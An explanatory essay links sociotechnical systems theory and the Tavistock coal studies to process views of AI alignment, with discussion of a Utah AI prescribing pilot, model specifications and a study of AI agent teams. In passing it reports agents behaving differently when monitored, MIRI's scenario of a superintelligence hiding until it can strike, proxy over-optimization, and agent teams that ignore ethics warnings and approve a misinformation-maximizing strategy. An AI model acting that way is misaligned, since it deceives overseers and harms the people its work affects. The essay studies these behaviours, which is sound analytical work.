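# Sociotechnical systems theory and science and technology studies as roots of process views of AI alignment

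## What it means to treat alignment as a process

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of the technical work focuses on training and testing individual models. Some researchers instead see alignment as a process that people, organizations and machines have to keep carrying out together for as long as a system is in use. This idea predates today's AI and has its roots in British research on industrial work after the Second World War and in science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology are made and used.

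A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers adjust these numbers using vast amounts of text until the model predicts well what comes next. It writes by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. It can search, run code or send messages, then use the result to choose its next step towards a goal.

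A model trained only to predict text will continue any text, good or bad, so developers train it further on human feedback. In the classic version, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the second model. They are therefore optimizing an estimate of human judgment, based on a limited set of comparisons.

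Alignment itself is harder to define. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the usual definition does not specify whose values count, to what degree, or by what standard.

### Two views, and three strengths of one of them

On the process view, alignment is a relation among models, people and institutions that has to be continually remade. It resembles road safety, which depends on drivers, signs and police as well as brakes. On the property view, alignment is a feature of a model that developers can produce in training and check before release.

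LaCroix structures the process view using the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the system's formal objective misses what the principal wanted, because the principal cannot see or check what the system does, or because several principals want different things. Progress on one of these problems does not guarantee progress on the others. LaCroix concludes that institutions have to manage alignment over time, and presents this as a complement to technical work.

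People who call alignment a process may be making claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the target changes. Laws, norms and users' wishes shift, so a model that matched them at release may not match them three years later. Someone who holds the property view can accept this with little difficulty by saying that a model is aligned as of a certain date and that the developer releases new versions to keep up.

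A stronger claim is that a model's behavior depends on the setting in which it is used. The same model may act differently when it has different instructions or tools, when other agents are around it, or when nobody reviews its work. Before release, testers check the settings they thought of, which gives weaker evidence about behavior in other settings. Developers can test more widely and train dispositions that hold across settings, but how well this works is an empirical question.

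The strongest claim is that nothing done in the laboratory settles whether an AI system serves people well. Training changes the odds, but the outcome stays open until users, employers and regulators have acted. This claim contradicts the property view, and the two milder claims do not establish it, because a flaw left by training could still decide how some systems turn out even if the conditions of use affect them all.

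### Großmann's three claims

Großmann (2026) rejects the property view in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The paper argues that alignment is not well defined, that nobody can guarantee it even where someone does define it, and that it would not be enough even where it looks achievable.

If people infer misalignment from bad results, almost any harm qualifies, because anyone can call it unintended afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 that invents the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The system was aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but if transformers later contributed to severe harm, anyone judging by consequences would have to call it misaligned. So the target has to be set beforehand, which raises three difficulties: deciding what the target should be when people disagree, finding out what people want and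 what an action will lead to, and keeping the target up to date as the answers change. AI systems may cause some of that change themselves. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for the way a widely used system alters the preferences by which people will later judge it.

According to Großmann, Gabriel and Keeling reply that aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process removes the need for a single correct set of values. Großmann answers that this only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but the move may be worth making, because people who disagree deeply about values often accept the same courts and elections.

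The argument that alignment can't be guaranteed starts with results from computer science. Großmann cites a proof by Agarwal that checking whether a network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method. For designs powerful enough to run any program, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Kale and colleagues found that monitoring is less reliable when agents know that someone is watching. Training from feedback optimizes a proxy for the true goal, and Gao and colleagues showed that optimizing the proxy further first improves true performance and then degrades it. Even rare failures become frequent at scale, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a hundred times a day if it is used a hundred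 million times a day.

Großmann concedes that the proofs concern worst cases and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. This concession is important. Undecidability has been known to limit the verification of ordinary software since the 1950s, yet engineers still verify particular programs by writing them so that verification is feasible. The process view faces the same difficulty, since nobody can prove that a regulator or a hospital will behave well under all conditions. The results count against certainty under either view and do little to favor one over the other.

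The claim that alignment is insufficient supports the process view more strongly. Großmann describes work by Ensign and colleagues on predictive policing, in which sending more officers to an area produces more observed crime there, which leads the model to send even more officers. This loop can escalate even when the officers accurately record what happens wherever they are. Groups of AI agents raise a similar worry. Shen and colleagues built multi-agent organizations from models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI. The organizations met business goals more effectively than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann infers that alignment "does not compose", so people must establish it again at each level, from model to group to society. The evidence is suggestive at best because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of the studies of groups shows that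 the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The argument also has a logical gap, because alignment can be insufficient for safety and still be a property of a model. Similarly, a wall made of sound bricks may not be sound, but soundness is still a property of each brick. A defender of the property view could accept everything about feedback loops and groups and conclude only that safety requires more than alignment. Großmann moves between that position and the stronger claim that alignment is not a property of models at all, but ends closer to the stronger claim, citing with approval McKinlay and colleagues' definition of value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The practical advice is the same on either reading. It is to monitor AI's effects on society after deployment, repeatedly reassess which uses need restricting, and keep those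 who deploy agents identifiable and accountable.

### Solving the problem first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 that turned early to the problem of aligning machines smarter than people, takes nearly the opposite position. It holds that AI development should stop until the alignment problem is solved. Großmann quotes this as an example of treating alignment as something to solve once and for all, but that reads a little too much into it. MIRI's sentence makes a solution the condition for resuming development, which is compatible with a lot of upkeep afterwards.

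People who insist on solving alignment first do so because an early failure could be irreversible. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* describes a misaligned superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, that makes itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively, after which nobody can correct the failure. Elsewhere, MIRI reports that its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. That figure is a judgment, and many researchers would put it far lower, but the argument for solving alignment first requires only a serious chance that an early failure would be unrecoverable.

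Both sides doubt that a technical solution is close. MIRI does not expect even a well-funded crash program to identify adequate solutions correctly, and wants a globally coordinated ban on developing superintelligence. Großmann worries that waiting for a solution that may never come will delay measures that societies already need. If he is right that general guarantees are out of reach, and MIRI's condition means such a guarantee, the ban would be permanent. Großmann's continual adaptation, in turn, would stop working when people need it most if MIRI is right about the decisive strike. The two sides disagree less about the meaning of the word alignment than about whether people will still be able to correct AI systems after releasing them.

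### An AI that prescribes acne treatment

For many current systems, they can. In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, under three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The app then produces an acne severity score, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). The system offers adults only topical treatments.

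Physician oversight decreases as the pilot goes on. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. In the third, a physician checks a sample every week. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), quoting the company, instead reports that two physicians approve each early prescription and that the last stage involves reviewing a 10% sample every month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

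The model itself reads the photographs and matches a face and a history to a treatment. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure depends partly on the cases and on which clinicians judged them, so it does not measure a property of the model alone. ASCO AI in Oncology also reports that the system can select only from treatment pathways that people approved in advance. An engineer could check that limit before release, so it fits the property view well enough, but it is a feature of the whole product and need not depend on how the model was trained.

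What happens to an unsuitable prescription also depends on how review is arranged, even if the model stays the same. In the first stage, a physician can stop it. In the second, the patient may have been using the cream for days before a physician looks at the case. In the last, probably nobody looks unless something visibly goes wrong. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month at that stage and ten are poor choices that cause no side effect, a random 10% sample will contain one of the ten on average, and none in about a third of months.

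The arrangement also includes legal terms. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring and bars it from disclaiming liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs. The state grants twelve months of relief from certain rules and expressly withholds its endorsement. If the relevant law changes, the state may require the parties to amend the agreement. How federal law applies is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

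The pilot partly fits each side. Its early stages treat good prescribing as the joint work of physicians and software, but the loosening makes sense only if the first few hundred cases are evidence of something stable about the system. Even if 500 patients pass without a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or roughly one patient in 170, by the usual 95% confidence bound. That is probably tolerable for acne creams, since serious harm was unlikely to begin with. The pilot is also the kind of narrow task under restricted conditions that Großmann concedes, so its success would be weak evidence about systems that do open-ended work.

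### Three older traditions

When, where and by whom is a technology's outcome settled, so that the alternatives are no longer open? In Utah, that might have happened when engineers and physicians drew up the list of treatments, or it might happen when an official signs off on the last stage, or when patients at home use the cream or forget to. Three bodies of research address this kind of question for earlier technologies, and they give different answers.

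Sociotechnical systems theory came out of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, formally founded in London in 1947. Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published its first classic study, on coal mining, in 1951, and Fred Emery later did much to turn the findings into a general theory. They treated people and equipment as one system when they depend on each other to do a job. They thought that the design of the work determined much of the outcome, and that the people doing the work could redesign it.

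Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, at the École des Mines in Paris, and John Law, in Britain, developed actor-network theory in the early 1980s. They studied how alliances form among people and things, without assuming in advance which of the two determined the outcome. On their account, an outcome is settled only as long as the alliance holds.

The approach called the social construction of technology dates from a 1984 article by Trevor Pinch, a British sociologist, and Wiebe Bijker, a Dutch sociologist trained as an engineer. They argued that different groups see the same device as different things, and that a design wins when those groups stop arguing about it, which may happen long after the inventor has finished. From the 1980s onward, other researchers, including the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, studied how people follow or abandon plans when using finished machines, repair them, fit them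 into their lives and form expectations of what will come next.

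## The coal-mining studies and the theory of sociotechnical systems

Sociotechnical systems theory started in the coal mines of postwar Britain. Coal was the country's main source of power in 1949, but output in the newly nationalized industry had not kept pace with mechanization, miners were leaving for factory jobs, and those who stayed missed about one shift in five. Trist (1981) recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, had asked the Tavistock Institute to compare a good mine with a bad one, but that researchers sent by the Board were not welcome at the coal face.

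The researchers gained access through Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute. He revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found men working a new seam in a way nobody at the Institute had seen. Small groups swapped jobs and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. They were rarely absent, had few accidents and produced a lot of coal. The area manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men had proposed who would do what. They told the researchers they had revived a practice from before mechanization, when a small group handled the whole job of getting coal.

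Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems* describes how small teams used to dig coal by hand from short faces, until machines made it possible to work one very long face instead. Mechanization had ended the older practice in most pits. The new "longwall" method ran on a daily cycle of three shifts. Men first undercut the coal with electric machines and cleared out the slot so that others could drill and blast the face. On the next shift, fillers shoveled the loose coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they went. Pullers then moved the conveyor and the steel supports forward for the next cut, while stonemen extended the tunnels. Every task depended on how well the previous one had been done, but managers gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. By Trist's account, supervision had become coercive.

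### Two coal faces compared

The best-known figures come from a later study, *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues compare two longwall faces in the same seam at neighboring pits, with the same cutting technology and set of jobs. On the conventional face, managers had divided the men into 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay sheet. On the other face, the men had formed a single team that shared one pay sheet equally and rotated tasks and shifts by its own rules. The researchers call this "composite" working.

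| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Tons of coal per manshift (one man working one shift) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Time on work outside the production cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
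| Weeks worked before losing a cut | 12 | 65 |

The conventional groups made work for one another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and set roof supports with little thought for how the pullers would cope with them. Nobody objected much to being left a mess, because the colliery paid extra for clearing it. This avoidable work took 25% of all time at the face, and unavoidable interruptions took another 7%. On the composite face, a man who left a mess left it for his own team, and perhaps for himself on a later shift.

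The raw difference in output, 51%, exaggerates the effect because the faces were not equally easy to work. The composite face had 26 inches of coal and 6 inches of stone, while the conventional one had 21 inches of coal and an inch and a half of stone. The conventional face also had a less effective haulage system. The researchers therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency, which was 5.6 tons per manshift for the composite face and 4.5 for the conventional one. The composite face actually produced 5.3 tons, or 95% of its potential, and the conventional face produced 3.5 tons, or 78%. After adjusting for conditions, the composite team did about 22% better than the conventional team.

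The figure of 4.5 tons already includes an allowance for the conventional face's poor haulage. Without that allowance, the conventional face reached only 67% of its potential, and the composite face's advantage grows to about 41%. Trist and colleagues argue that the conventional system caused some of the haulage trouble, because managers kept taking men off maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind. The true advantage could lie anywhere between the figures with and without the allowance, and both depend on the researchers' own estimates of potential. Trist's 1981 history gives a figure of 25%, apparently for the same pair, and describes the faces as "similar in every respect" except work organization, which the original account does not support.

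One pair of faces is also very little evidence. Trist and colleagues say that the comparison is enough to establish "the direction, if not the magnitude" of the effect, but also that the better conventional faces would outproduce the weaker composite ones. If the two ranges overlap, a single pair could have pointed in the wrong direction by chance. The evidence for the direction comes less from the tonnage than from the detailed record of how the conventional groups hindered each other.

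Pay is a more serious problem for the study. On the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on the team's output, while the conventional system paid each group for its own task and for cleaning up after the others. A filler who shares a bonus with 40 other men has a financial reason not to leave coal behind, whether or not he enjoys the variety. Kelly (1979), in *Job redesign*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the sociotechnical cases and other job redesign schemes, argues that this was the general pattern. For all but a minority of employees, Kelly attributes the gains to changes in pay, control and methods and to the elimination of labor. On this account, the gains often came from workers working harder or losing their jobs.

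A second comparison by Trist and colleagues partly avoids the problem. It covers the same composite team and another on an adjacent face, in the same pit and under the same pay agreement. Men on the first face rotated through many jobs, while those on the second tended to stick to one. The rotating team extracted only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When the work got much heavier, however, one-day absences doubled among the men who stuck to one job and hardly changed among those who rotated. With pay held constant, the difference in organization showed more clearly in absence than in output. But because both teams were composite, their organization differed much less than in the first comparison, and nobody can tell from these figures how much of the 22% came from pay.

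Kelly's criticism weakens the explanation more than the basic result. Emery counted methods of payment as part of the social system. If miners produce more coal with the same machinery when they are paid differently, then social arrangements affect output, even if the men's satisfaction with their work had little to do with the increase.

### Organizational choice and joint optimization

The Tavistock researchers used their results to argue against technological determinism, the view that a technology determines how people must organize around it. Engineers of the time designed whatever organization the machinery seemed to require. Coal Board managers believed that self-managing groups could not work on a longwall, but the composite face showed that they could. Trist and his coauthors used the term "organizational choice" to mean that the same technology permits more than one way of organizing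 the work. The small sample does not weaken this claim, since one such team running a longwall for 65 weeks without losing a cut is enough to show that it can be done. The choice was still limited, because the timetable for lifting coal up the shaft fixed which tasks belonged to which shift, and a team could not change that by rotating its members.

Emery formulated the idea of joint optimization in the 1960s. It means designing the social and technical parts of a work system together, because optimizing either part alone makes the whole system worse than it could be. Albert Cherns later built a list of design principles around the idea, and Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* describes it as the tradition's constant objective.

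Let T be the technology, S the form of organization, and F(T, S) how well the work gets done. If an engineer picks the best T for the existing organization and a manager then picks the best S for that T, the result may be worse than if they had chosen both at once. This can happen only if T and S interact, so that the best organization depends on the technology. If F were the sum of a technical contribution and a social one, the engineer and the manager could choose separately and do just as well.

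The longwall comparison can't show such an interaction, because it held the technology constant. A proper test needs at least two technologies, each with at least two forms of organization. The wider Tavistock record is mixed. Researchers found self-managing groups doing well on short faces, long faces and automatic looms, which suggests that the best organization did not depend much on the machinery. But attempts in the late 1960s to introduce multi-skilled teams in highly mechanized mines had little success. The coal studies therefore support organizational choice better than joint optimization.

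### Why the method did not spread

The industry did not generally adopt composite working, despite its apparent benefits for output and for the miners. The Coal Board's divisional managers stopped the research at the Yorkshire colliery and objected to any mention of the new seam in Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper. According to Trist, they feared a shift in power towards autonomous groups at a time when they wanted tighter control to speed up mechanization. In the East Midlands, teams of 20 to 25 men were carrying out every operation within a single shift, with unusually high output. A new divisional chairman ended the research there. The regional union then negotiated special pay for machine operators, which split the teams, and the conventional system returned within a year or two.

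The Institute sent its results from the Durham coalfield to the Board in 1958. According to Trist, nobody disputed them, but the Board was closing uneconomic pits and did not want to upset its relations with the union. The union's national executive never replied. Trist adds that unconscious envy of the innovators may have played a part, though this is hard to test. There were plainer reasons for resistance. Composite working made one of the three officials in charge of shifts unnecessary, and some of the supervisors below them felt their jobs had vanished.

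Events in India followed a similar course. In 1953 A.K. Rice, a Tavistock researcher, suggested to workers at the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad that a group of them might take charge of a group of looms. The workers returned the next day with their own scheme. The results surpassed expectations, and the company, which employed 9,000 people, extended the method to its non-automatic weaving sheds. Other mills did not adopt it. The leader of the city's textile union told Trist in 1976 that their owners did not want to share power. At Calico, the automatic sheds kept the group method, but the non-automatic sheds gradually returned to conventional working as training lapsed and new middle managers arrived who knew little about the experiment.

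Conditions were better in Norway, where the national confederations of employers and unions jointly backed a research program from 1962. Emery and the Norwegian researcher Einar Thorsrud set up four major experiments in factories. Three lasted, but Norwegian industry as a whole did not copy them. Mumford reports that workers distrusted any change that came from management and that engineers saw a threat to their status. The ideas did better in Sweden, where young people were refusing the dullest jobs and employers needed a remedy. By 1973, Sweden had between 500 and 1,000 projects to improve work.

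These histories suggest that boards, owners and national unions decided whether a way of working would survive, often for reasons unrelated to how well it performed. However, most of this account comes from Trist, who had every reason to think his results deserved a better reception, and some managers may simply have doubted that the gains would last. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, give a less gloomy account of British miners, whose groups kept much of their autonomy through changes in pay and new machinery. They lost it only when management imposed full automation, with surveillance systems that let managers monitor the work. This fits a little awkwardly with the idea of organizational choice, because a technology did eventually narrow the options, although management chose to install it.

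### Teams of AI agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. The teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. Großmann infers from this result that alignment does not compose, meaning that a model that behaves well on its own may not behave equally well in an organization built from it.

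The researchers built 12 tasks in which the profitable course conflicts with the ethical one. Ten ask a consultancy for a business proposal, and each draws on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency. In one, a regional bank wants higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The other two tasks ask a software team to write a program. One program recommends news articles from a collection in which the fake stories tend to attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis when treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's written principles. The researchers scored the programs by running them and counting the fake articles recommended or the sepsis cases missed.

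With Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams did on the consultancy tasks. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed all refusals. Human raters, who were crowdworkers and not ethicists, also scored the single agents higher. They judged 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them, and gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

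The transcripts show a division of labor like that of the conventional longwall. A manager agent split the job into pieces, and agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, completed them without considering the ethics of the whole. Some agents did raise concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced system but approved the strategy anyway. Agents working alone saw the whole problem and always reasoned explicitly about ethics.

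Unlike the divided groups in the mine, which were worse at the job itself, the divided AI teams were better at the job they had been given. They did worse at meeting a constraint that nobody had written into the sub-tasks, so a manager who looked only at business results would have seen no problem.

Shen and colleagues also ran a kind of test that the coal studies lacked, one that can measure the interaction between model and organization. They compared Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, each working alone and in teams. On the consultancy tasks, working in a team lowered the ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.483 with the older model and by only 0.045 with the newer one. On the sepsis task the drop shrank from 0.154 to 0.007. On the news task it stayed at 0.142, although the newer model scored better both alone and in teams. The effect of the organization therefore depended on the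 model in two of the three settings, as joint optimization would predict.

This result also gives some support to the property view, because switching to the newer model nearly removed the problem in those two settings. But it also nearly removed the teams' business advantage over single agents. Nobody could have known from testing the models alone that the news task would be the exception.

Another of their findings fits the Tavistock account less well. The researchers sampled 90 different consultancies, varying the hierarchy, the number of agents from 3 to 16, the mix of roles and who could email whom. None of this made much difference to the ethics gap. Instructions to individual agents mattered more. Giving a larger share of the agents benign instructions raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. None of the consultancies rotated agents through every job, the practice that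 distinguished the composite miners, so an untried form of organization may work better.

Not every model shows the gap either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's principles when working alone but not in a team. A few clear examples are enough to support this, as with the claim about organizational choice.

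### More code and fewer releases than expected

The AI teams contained no people, so they can't show what happens when people work with a powerful technical component. Software development offers plenty of evidence on that. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two produced afterwards.

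Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage. With all three kinds of tool, developers worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install.

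Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose for simplicity that code C and human effort H count equally at some stage, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

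Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

This is close to what Emery's theory predicts when a company improves the technical part of a system and leaves the rest alone. Releases still went up, so the study supports the modest reading of joint optimization, that the whole does less well than it could, and gives no sign that the tools made things worse. The study is limited because the developers chose when to adopt the tools, the data leave out software that companies build for internal use, and a count of releases is a poor measure of quality. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common overall from mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

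The bottleneck may also ease as the tools improve. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and agents that work alongside developers raised them by about 20%. An MIT Sloan article on the research concludes that the benefit from AI depends on easing constraints at later stages. One way to do that is to let AI review and release the code as well. People would then no longer be present at the stage where they can catch mistakes, and a company that counted only releases would not notice that this check was gone.

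## How much a designer should specify in advance

Anyone who designs a system for other people to run has to decide what to settle in advance and what to leave to them. The composite miners, for example, chose who did which job, but not the seam, the machinery or the hours when coal could go up the shaft. The Tavistock researchers and their successors thought designers usually settle too much.

The sociotechnical rule of minimal critical specification is that a designer should fix no more than is essential. Its usual source is *Socio-Technical Design* (1974) by P. G. Herbst, who had earlier studied a single coal-face team mathematically. Cherns included the rule among nine design principles in a 1976 article. Mumford restates the nine principles roughly as follows.

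| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Compatibility | Use a democratic process to design democratic work |
| Minimal critical specification | Fix what is essential and nothing more |
| Sociotechnical criterion | Control unavoidable deviations as close as possible to where they start |
| Multifunctionality | Give people more skills than a normal day requires |
| Boundary location | Divide groups where the work has a natural break, and let knowledge cross the divide |
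| Information flow | Send information first to the people who will act on it |
| Support congruence | Make management and social support reward the behavior the design relies on |
| Human values | Provide jobs with some challenge, learning and room for decisions |
| Incompletion | Keep redesigning as demands and conditions change |

Under minimal critical specification, designers must leave most things open, but they must also specify whatever is essential. Mumford notes that people often take this to mean giving a group clear objectives and letting it work out the means.

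Incompletion follows from the same concern about the future. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* describes both principles as ways to keep options open for future jobholders and unpredictable events. Cherns revised the list in 1987. *ソシオ・テクニカル・デザインの原則の展開と今日的意義*, a Japanese history of the principles by Morita (森田, 2007), gives a version that includes power and authority and the organization of the transition to a new design. These two additions were sensible, given what had happened to self-managing groups in the coalfields.

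In this vocabulary, a deviation is any departure from the expected standard, such as a badly placed roof support. Cherns wanted the group that runs into a deviation to fix it without waiting for a supervisor. Trist describes a method for this that was developed at a Norwegian paper mill in 1964. Workers, technicians and supervisors listed the deviations that significantly affected output, quality or cost, and drew up a table showing who controlled each one. They also looked for deviations that one group was passing on to another.

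According to *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a summary of the 1976 article, Cherns argued for all this on grounds of efficiency and reliability rather than morality. An argument from reliability can apply to any agent that meets its conditions, whereas an argument that workers deserve discretion would have little bearing on software.

### Spare people and spare skills

Emery distinguished two ways to prepare for trouble. With redundancy of parts, each part does one simple thing and the designer keeps spares. Trist's example is the unskilled worker in a narrow job, who takes little time to train and costs little to replace. With redundancy of functions, each part can do several things, so the same parts can recombine when something goes wrong.

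Suppose a team has four tasks to staff every day and five people, each of whom is absent one day in ten, independently of the others. Four of them are specialists, and the fifth can cover only the first task. All four tasks have someone on them when the other three specialists turn up and at least one of the two people for the first task does:

0.9³ × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.72

If everyone can do everything, any four people are enough:

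0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

The team is fully staffed on 72% of days in the first case and 92% in the second. Four specialists without a fifth person would be fully staffed on 66% of days. Hiring a spare specialist for every task would raise that to 96% but require eight people, while six versatile people would reach 98%.

British mines had a problem of this kind in the late 1960s. Trist reports that Hugh Murray, a Tavistock colleague, found that narrow specialization and high absence together disrupted production widely. Managers sent men wherever in the mine their specialty was short, and the teams had little cohesion.

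The calculation leaves out the cost of training everyone in everything and the practice people lose by rotating. It also depends heavily on absences being independent. If the same illness kept all five people at home on the same days, the team would be fully staffed on 90% of days however many skills each person had. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case of redundancy of functions, since one model can write code, read a contract and review another copy's work. But the copies have the same weaknesses, so their mistakes are not independent, and five copies checking one another may all miss the same error.

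### The argument for leaving things open

The case for minimal critical specification rests on three premises:

1. Designers cannot foresee every case that will come up.
2. The people doing the work know more than the designers about the case in front of them.
3. Those people share the purpose of the work, and others can correct them when they go wrong.

If all three hold, a designer should fix only the essentials and leave the rest to the people doing the work.

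Hardly anyone disputes that designers lack foresight. The assumption that workers have the local knowledge they need is a little less secure, even when those workers are human. Mumford reports a lesson from Volvo's Kalmar plant, where a single group assembled an entire car. Self-managing groups separated by space and time found it harder to coordinate than bureaucratically organized groups did, and they needed excellent information systems. Each group may have known its own work well but too little about the other groups' work.

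The early researchers could mostly assume a shared purpose, since composite miners shared their pay. The miners could also always be corrected. Trist says that no group in an organization can be completely autonomous, and that supervisors should manage the conditions around a group while the group manages its own activities. Without a shared purpose or any means of correction, the argument for discretion becomes an argument against it, because someone who knows more than the designer and wants something else can do more damage with discretion than without it.

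Lawyers and economists call a version of this problem incomplete contracting. No contract can cover every contingency, because some can't be foreseen, some cost too much to negotiate, and some can't be proved in court. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, apply the idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They consider a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and knocks over a vase because the reward doesn't account for it. A human employee whose contract didn't mention the vase would still walk around it, because law and custom fill gaps in the contract. The robot has no access to either. They conclude that designers should try to write better rewards and also give AI systems the ability to learn and apply the norms that complete human contracts.

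Cherns could specify little because workers already knew a great deal about what an employer would and wouldn't want. Language models have learned much of this from text, and a current model could easily explain why the robot should avoid the vase. But it may not act on that norm when nobody has mentioned it.

### A constitution and a specification

AI developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they train the models to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) leaves most decisions to the model's judgment. Anthropic compares Claude to a senior professional, whom people trust to use judgment instead of following a checklist. The document sets only a few "hard constraints", which are things Claude should never do whatever the arguments, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

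*Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's introduction to its constitution for Claude, explains that fixed rules make a model's actions more predictable and transparent, and easier to test. But a model can apply them badly in unforeseen situations. Anthropic therefore explains its reasons at length, hoping that the model will apply them to new cases and ideally agree with them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instead centers on a chain of command, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher level when two conflict. Hard rules are at the top, and neither users nor developers can override them. Most are prohibitions, covering catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the chain of command itself. Defaults rank below the hard rules and apply until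 someone asks for something else. A model can adjust its tone based on context, but it should depart from its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when a user or developer explicitly tells it to.

For gray areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and short examples. An agent whose work has side effects should prefer reversible actions and keep them in proportion to the task. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without first demanding an ethical justification for the business.

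Both companies fix a small core and leave the rest open, much as Cherns recommended, but Anthropic gives more of the discretion to the model and OpenAI gives more to developers and users. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of the social good, it would be adjudicating morality for everyone. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on people's ability to direct the model. Anthropic wants the model to share its purpose as well, but does not rely on that alone, as its use of hard constraints shows.

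OpenAI's account also gives some reason to doubt the model's local knowledge. Unlike a miner, who could look at the roof, a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, which rarely shows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the answer, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The model still has more information about the conversation than the people who wrote its instructions months earlier. But the user often knows more than either, which is a good reason to let users override defaults, except when the user poses the danger.

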